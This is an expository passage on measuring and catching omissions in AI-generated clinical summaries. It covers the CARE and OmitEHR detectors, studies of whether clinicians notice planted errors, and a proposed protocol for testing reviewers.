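In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the hospital first decides what share of omissions it is willing to miss. The method then looks for thresholds that stay within that limit while giving reviewers as little as possible to read.

The method needs calibration records, which are past records with machine-written summaries and known omissions. In the study, GPT-5 labeled each sentence of the source record as important or not, using a human-written summary as a guide, and labeled whether the machine-written summary covered it. An important sentence that the machine-written summary doesn't cover is a true omission.

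A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then rates every source sentence five times without seeing the human-written summary. For importance, "essential" counts as 1, "relevant" as 0.5 and "not relevant" as 0. For coverage, "covered" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "omitted" as 0. The sentence's importance and coverage scores are the averages of its five ratings, and its non-coverage is 1 minus its coverage. CARE shows the sentence to the reviewer if its importance is at least τ and its non-coverage is at least γ.

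The note for the woman with the bladder infection lacks her reaction to penicillin. If GPT-5-mini rates the sentence about hives essential four times and relevant once, and judges it omitted all five times, the sentence's importance is 0.9 and its non-coverage is 1. Both scores exceed the study's thresholds for consultations, which are 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for non-coverage, so the reviewer would see the sentence. The reviewer would not see the burning pain, which is important but covered, or the trip to Wales, which is missing but unimportant.

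The loss for a record X is the share of its true omissions that the reviewer never sees:

L(τ, γ, X) = true omissions not shown / all true omissions

Hiding one omission out of 20 gives a loss of 0.05. A record with no omissions has a loss of 0.

### Why the two thresholds need joint calibration

Calibrating the importance threshold first and then adding a coverage threshold to cut the reading can hide too many omissions, because the first threshold may already use up the permitted misses. Suppose the importance threshold hides 14% of omissions, just within a 15% limit. If the coverage threshold then hides a quarter of the rest, because GPT-5-mini wrongly classifies them as covered by the summary, the total loss is about 36%. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold in this way, the average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the type of record.

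CARE instead tests the thresholds in pairs, with 21 possible values for each and 441 pairs in all. It fixes the order of the tests in advance, starting with the lowest thresholds, and stops at the first pair for which the calibration records don't provide strong enough evidence that the average loss is within the limit. If CARE tested every pair and chose the best, an unsafe pair could look safe by luck because there would be so many attempts. With the fixed order, an unsafe pair can get through only if the first unsafe pair in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Of the pairs that passed, CARE uses the one that gives reviewers the fewest sentences to read.

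The test also sets a minimum number of calibration records. The best possible result is a loss of zero on every record. If the true average loss were 15%, at most 85% of records could have a loss of zero, since no record's loss can exceed 1. The chance of seeing n such records in a row is then at most 0.85ⁿ. To reach 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

0.85¹⁸ = 0.054, but 0.85¹⁹ = 0.046

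Even with perfect results, at least 19 records are needed. A limit of 5% would require at least 59, and a limit of 1% would require 299.

With fewer than 19 calibration records, CARE has to show reviewers the whole record. Using more than 19 reduces how much they have to read. CARE showed them 34 sentences per consultation with 25 calibration records and 17 with 75.

### How much reviewers have to read

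Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, with a limit of 15% and 95% confidence.

| Source record | Sentences | Shown to reviewer | Average loss | Records with an omission still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 7.9 | 2.1 (26%) | 2.0% | 3% |
| Consultations | 52.0 | 15.2 (29%) | 5.7% | 12% |
| Hospital stays | 115.3 | 71.4 (62%) | 10.4% | 63% |
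| Long discharge records | 358.5 | 235.8 (66%) | 9.1% | 94% |
| Research articles | 169.3 | 122.4 (72%) | 7.4% | 56% |

CARE stayed within the limit for every type of record, but it saved much less reading on the long ones. In the study's trial, clinicians took about eight seconds per source sentence to do a review. At that pace, reviewing the sentences shown would take two minutes for a consultation and 31 minutes for a long discharge record. About 19% of the sentences shown from the discharge records repeated something already shown, because staff copy text from one note to the next. Hiding the repeats would save some of that time.

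In a sample of 16 hospital stays, GPT-5 labelled about 17 omissions per record. At that rate, only about one in five of the 71 sentences shown to reviewers would be a true omission. Higher thresholds would give reviewers less to read but hide more omissions. The pair of thresholds with the best F1 on the hospital stays showed reviewers only 30 sentences but hid 40% of the omissions.

The guarantee adds to the reviewer's workload. Skipping the sequence of tests and choosing whichever pair appeared to meet the limit with the least reading would have reduced the reading for consultations from 15.2 sentences to 9.6. The average loss would then have been 15.0%, with no margin for an unlucky choice of calibration records.

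### What an average guarantee leaves out

CARE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average loss over future records of the same kind will be no more than 15%. The 95% refers to the random choice of calibration records, not to the share of patients protected. For consultations, the average loss was 5.7%, but in the worst 5% of cases at least half of the omissions never reached the reviewer.

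The average also includes records whose summaries have no omissions, which count as zero. If half of all summaries had no omissions, CARE could hide 30% of the omissions in the other half and still meet the limit.

Every omission has the same weight, so the average loss can be low even when a detector misses rare critical facts. Suppose each summary omits 20 facts, one of which is a drug allergy. A detector that showed every omission except the allergies would have a loss of 5%, well within the limit. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could weight omissions by severity, but their data had no clinically validated weights.

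An overall target can also conceal poor results for a group of patients. If one record in ten came from a consultation with an interpreter, and CARE hid 60% of the omissions in those records and 9% in the rest, the overall loss would be 14.1%. The hospital would meet its target even though most of the omissions in the interpreted consultations were hidden. It could calibrate separately for each group, or for critical facts alone, but each calibration would need its own records. If 5% of summaries omitted a critical fact, finding 19 such summaries would take about 380 records.

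The guarantee also depends on what GPT-5 labels as an omission. On 15 consultations, the loss was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's. The sample is small, and most of these consultations were also used to set the thresholds. But the second clinician's figure is above the limit, so a hospital that trusts its own clinicians more than GPT-5 should calibrate on their labels, which the method allows.

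### Learning importance from past summaries

Running CARE costs from $0.003 for a radiology report to $0.87 for a long discharge record, and most of that cost comes from rating the importance of every sentence. OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' 2026 detector, avoids this step by learning from summaries that clinicians have already written.

GPT-5-mini produced the training labels by comparing the notes from 5,000 admissions with the hospital courses clinicians had written. This cost $678 and only has to be done once. Lin and colleagues then trained a small language model on 3,500 of the admissions to predict those labels. For a new admission, the small model scores every sentence for salience, and a larger model checks whether the machine-written summary covers the 100 highest-scoring sentences. Any that the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions, ranked by salience.

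The larger model checks only 100 sentences, so its cost doesn't grow with the number of sentences in the record. Screening one summary took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the larger model rate every sentence for importance as well would have cost about six times as much.

Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 25 hospital courses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each approach, without knowing which one had produced them.

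| Omissions confirmed per summary | Learned salience | Importance rated by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

Learned salience's advantage over GPT-5-mini came from candidates further down the list. At least one clinician confirmed 48% of the top candidates from learned salience and 52% of those from GPT-5-mini. Over the top five candidates for each summary, the figures were 64% and 38%. When clinicians rejected one of OmitEHR's candidates, they usually said it was unimportant, not that the summary already covered it, which suggests that judging importance is still harder than checking what the summary covers.

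These results don't show how many omissions OmitEHR misses. A reviewer who reads ten candidates per summary has a predictable workload, but no limit on the share of omissions missed. CARE limits that share but makes the workload less predictable. The top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini had labelled as reflected in the clinician's hospital course, so the larger model never checked the other 48%. Taking the top 200 would raise the 52% to 76% and roughly double the cost of the coverage checks.

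The review also had no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so we don't know how readily the clinicians accepted whatever they saw. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled themselves, GPT-5-mini ranked importance about as well as the learned model (AUC 0.857 against 0.820, a difference that could be chance). The clinicians' review is the better evidence for learned salience, but it covers only 25 admissions at one medical center.

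### Whether the detector learns clinicians' blind spots

A model trained on past summaries learns what clinicians wrote, which may not be what they should have written. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that those summaries "may not capture all clinically important information". Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' consultation notes with the transcripts and found gaps in the notes.

Occasional lapses should do little damage. If one doctor in 50 forgets to mention a new blood thinner, the model still learns from the other 49 summaries that blood thinners belong in a summary. Habits that most clinicians share are more serious. If clinicians rarely mention in hospital courses that a patient lives alone, the model will give that fact a low score, even when living alone determines whether the patient can go home safely.

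Some omissions make sense in their original setting but are misleading elsewhere. Discharge summaries often have a separate section for allergies, so a doctor may have no reason to repeat them in the hospital course. A detector trained only on hospital courses could learn to treat allergies as unimportant and fail to flag a missing one in a summary that has no such section.

The clinicians' review can't settle this objection. The reviewers saw only the highest-ranked candidates, so they couldn't point out facts that the model had ranked too low. The reviewers may also share the habits of the colleagues whose summaries were used to train the model. CARE has a similar weakness when its labels come from comparing against a human-written summary.

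The problem could grow over time. Lin and colleagues used summaries written before language models were widely used. If a hospital retrained the detector on newer summaries, many of them drafted by these models, the detector could learn to miss the omissions it is supposed to catch.

A hospital could test whether the detector ranks critical facts too low by having clinicians list those facts in a sample of records, without looking at past summaries, and comparing their list with the detector's ranking. It could also send certain kinds of fact, such as allergies and suicidal thoughts, to the coverage check whatever their salience score. This would add little work, but it would protect only the kinds of fact that someone had thought to include.

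## Testing whether human reviewers notice what is missing

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs a summary to catch the software's mistakes, but a signature doesn't show that the clinician compared the summary with the source record. To notice a missing fact, the signer has to remember it from the consultation or find it by rereading the record. A doctor signing a scribe's note was at the consultation and might remember the fact, but one approving a summary of years of notes may never have seen it.

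Human review clearly helps with some errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on scribes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition garbles or drops single words, which often leaves a sentence that looks wrong on its own, while a summary that omits an allergy can read perfectly well. Reviewers still miss many dropped words. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

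### Why researchers plant errors

Counting the errors that reviewers report doesn't show how many they missed. In a five-country study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have raised many false alarms.

A planted-error study avoids this problem because the researchers know which errors the summaries contain. They start with summaries they have checked, delete a fact from some, add a false statement to others, and leave the rest unchanged. The people who would normally approve such summaries then review and edit them as usual. The researchers count how many of the deleted facts are restored and how many of the false statements are removed in the approved versions.

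Biro and colleagues, who also audited two commercial scribes, ran a study of this kind on replies to patients' online messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics each reviewed 18 AI-generated drafts. Four drafts were flawed, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

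In a study described in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, including four with errors. For each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Only five caught the missed ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

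Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies, and suggest that people may not share model judges' particular weakness on omissions. They call the comparison indicative only, and the evidence is thin. Each of the 20 physicians reviewed two drafts with an omission and two with an inaccuracy, which makes 40 chances to catch each kind of error. Even if those chances were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points.

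The task was also easier than checking a summary, because the physician only had to read a patient's short message and recognize the danger. The reader of a hospital summary may have to notice that one fact is missing from hundreds of sentences.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, reviewers could become less careful as software improves and catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

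### Errors that reviewers left in discharge documents

An October 2026 preprint tested how clinicians review model-drafted discharge documents in a working children's emergency department, without planting errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive documents that either staff assembled from templates or an open-weight model drafted and clinicians edited. The analysis covered 59 template-based documents and 58 drafted by the model.

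| Error in the model's drafts | Number | Corrected by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Both are errors of commission, so the contrast shows that reviewers can also miss false statements that look plausible. A wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like an ordinary medical term, so the clinician has to check the chart to spot the mistake. Yesil does not report how often reviewers caught omissions.

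Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that its staff were reviewing carefully. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. But with only 58 model-drafted documents, such discrepancies could still occur in up to about 5% of records.

Editing can make a document less complete. In a South Korean study reported by JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a model's help. Raters scored the model's unedited drafts at 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the physicians' edited versions at 4.23 and the notes they wrote without the model at 4.03. The physicians may have cut details that nobody needed, but the scores don't support the assumption that a clinician's edits will fill the gaps in a draft.

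### Highlighting possible omissions for reviewers

CARE is meant to help reviewers find omissions by flagging source sentences that a summary may have left out. Bedi and colleagues tested whether it helps in a small trial where three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations and hospital stays alongside the source records. The clinicians highlighted important content missing from each summary and then edited the summary. CARE's flags appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

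| Share of omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The 79.0% is what Bedi and colleagues call assisted coverage. It counts an omission as soon as the screen shows it, whether or not the clinician responds. The 60.3% counts only what the clinicians marked themselves. Subtracting the published figures from one another shows what happened to the omissions in the reviews with flags:

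| | Clinician highlighted it | Clinician did not |
|---|---|---|
| CARE flagged it | 38.0% | 18.7% |
| CARE did not flag it | 22.3% | 21.0% |

The 18.7% accounts for the whole difference between the two main figures. In those cases the clinician may have overlooked the flag, judged the sentence unimportant, or seen no need to mark something that CARE had already marked. The study didn't record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so we can't tell which of these happened.

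The breakdown also gives some evidence that the clinicians didn't rely on the flags so much that they stopped searching the rest of the record. They found just over half of the omissions CARE missed (22.3 of 43.3 percentage points), which matches their success rate without flags. However, the omissions CARE missed may have been easier or harder to find than the others.

The flags clearly increased what reached the screen, but there is weaker evidence that they helped clinicians notice more. The rise from 50.4% to 60.3% had a p-value of 0.08 in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. All three clinicians improved, but their starting points and gains varied widely.

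| Clinician | Own highlights, no flags | Own highlights, with flags | Assisted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 68% |

A hospital whose reviewers resembled the third clinician would have far more to gain from flags than one whose reviewers resembled the first.

Reviews took 11.4 minutes on average without flags and 11.3 with them. Better coverage didn't lead to better summaries. In a GPT-5 check of 70 edited versions, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. No clinician scored the final versions. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, which may have left little for the flags to improve.

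The omission labels also came from GPT-5, and the clinicians often disagreed with them. Without flags, the clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, only 15.2% of which GPT-5 had labeled as omissions. The records in the two collections averaged 52 and 115 sentences, so highlighting 33 at random would have covered roughly 36% of the omissions. The clinicians covered 50.4%, which is better but not by much. CARE displayed about 25 flags per review, which covered 56.7% of the omissions, compared with roughly 29% expected by chance. CARE's advantage may come partly from using GPT-5-mini, which is closely related to the model that produced the labels.

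The three clinicians were also co-authors of the study. They knew they were looking for omissions and had the source record and more than 11 minutes per summary. Fox and colleagues therefore treat the 50.4% as an optimistic upper limit on what clinicians would catch. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE, so the results don't describe the current one.

Without flags, clinicians in the study removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinations, close to the 50.4% of omissions they highlighted. This again suggests that people don't miss omissions much more often than commissions when someone asks them to look for both, though in routine work nobody gives them that instruction each time.

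### Why complaints undercount omissions

Once a tool is in use, hospitals often monitor it through users' complaints. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco submitted through the scribe Abridge. The data covered 50,123 consultations between June 2024 and October 2025.

Physicians commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left a comment, and one of them wrote 151. After removing groups of comments unrelated to safety, the researchers had 390 left. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses. Another 59 mostly concerned missing parts of discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery. A group of 67 about sleep medicine seems to reflect one specialist who commented often, so its size is weak evidence of how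 well the scribe handles sleep disorders.

The 0.93% is a rate of comments, not errors. In their census of three other scribes, Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. If that rate applied in San Francisco, about 7,700 of the notes would have lacked something important, more than 16 times the total number of comments. The products and settings differ, so this is only a rough guide to how many omissions might go unreported.

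A complaint about an omission requires an omission, a clinician who notices it and a decision to report it:

expected complaints = N × r × d × q

Suppose 15.4% of notes have an omission, clinicians notice 30% of those omissions, and they report 5% of the ones they notice. Then 1,000 notes contain 154 with an omission, clinicians notice about 46, and the hospital receives two or three complaints. If clinicians noticed half as many omissions, complaints would also halve, and the software would appear to have improved.

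Dai and colleagues note that physicians may also correct an error without reporting it. At the European hospital that introduced an assistant for all its staff, Yuksel found that feedback fell after a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, and called for automated monitoring to supplement the feedback.

Surveys reach more people, but respondents can still judge only the omissions they notice. Dai and colleagues analyzed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, some of whom praised the scribes' thoroughness while others complained of missing histories and examinations.

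Complaints are useful for finding problems, since a single credible report of a missing allergy justifies an investigation. They can also supply realistic errors to plant in summaries when testing reviewers. Estimating how common omissions are requires checking a random sample of signed summaries against their records, including summaries that nobody complained about.

### A minimum protocol

A hospital can run its own planted-error test in a training copy of its record system, where no altered summary can reach a patient's chart. The chest-pain note shows what the test material might look like.

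| Change to the summary | Severity | Reviewer succeeds if the approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin allergy deleted | Critical | Records the allergy |
| "Lives alone" deleted, in a summary for the discharge nurse | Critical | Records that he lives alone |
| Diabetes treatment deleted | Supporting | Records metformin |
| Lung examination added | Supporting | Doesn't mention the examination |
| None | – | Contains no new error |

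The test should include omissions and commissions at each severity grade, and the evaluator should report the two separately. Some omissions should remove a fact from one place in the summary but leave a mention of it elsewhere. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on how often people notice omissions of this kind.

Most of the summaries in the test should have no errors, because reviewers who see an error every few minutes will search harder than they do at work. If 15% of the summaries have errors, each reviewer needs to read about 67 to see ten that do. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that pace the test takes about five hours, so it should run over several sessions.

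The reviewers should be the people who normally sign the summaries, with their usual time and access to the source record. The software should log whether they open the record. If reviewers miss an omitted allergy without opening the record, the hospital may need to change the workflow, but if they did open it, they may need help finding the allergy there.

To test a detector, the evaluator should randomly decide which reviews display its flags. Each reviewer should see each record only once but work both with and without flags, so that differences between reviewers don't distort the comparison. The planted omissions should include some that the detector misses, to show whether reviewers stop looking beyond the flags. The main result should be the share of planted errors corrected in the approved summaries. The evaluator should also report how long the reviews took and how often reviewers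 introduced new errors.

Detecting an increase in the catch rate from 30% to 50% would take about 90 independent planted errors in each condition. If each reviewer sees ten errors per condition, and outcomes for the same reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a cautious plan would use about 170 errors per condition and 17 reviewers. Comparing each reviewer's results with and without flags could reduce the number needed. Testing critical omissions separately would require planting enough of them.
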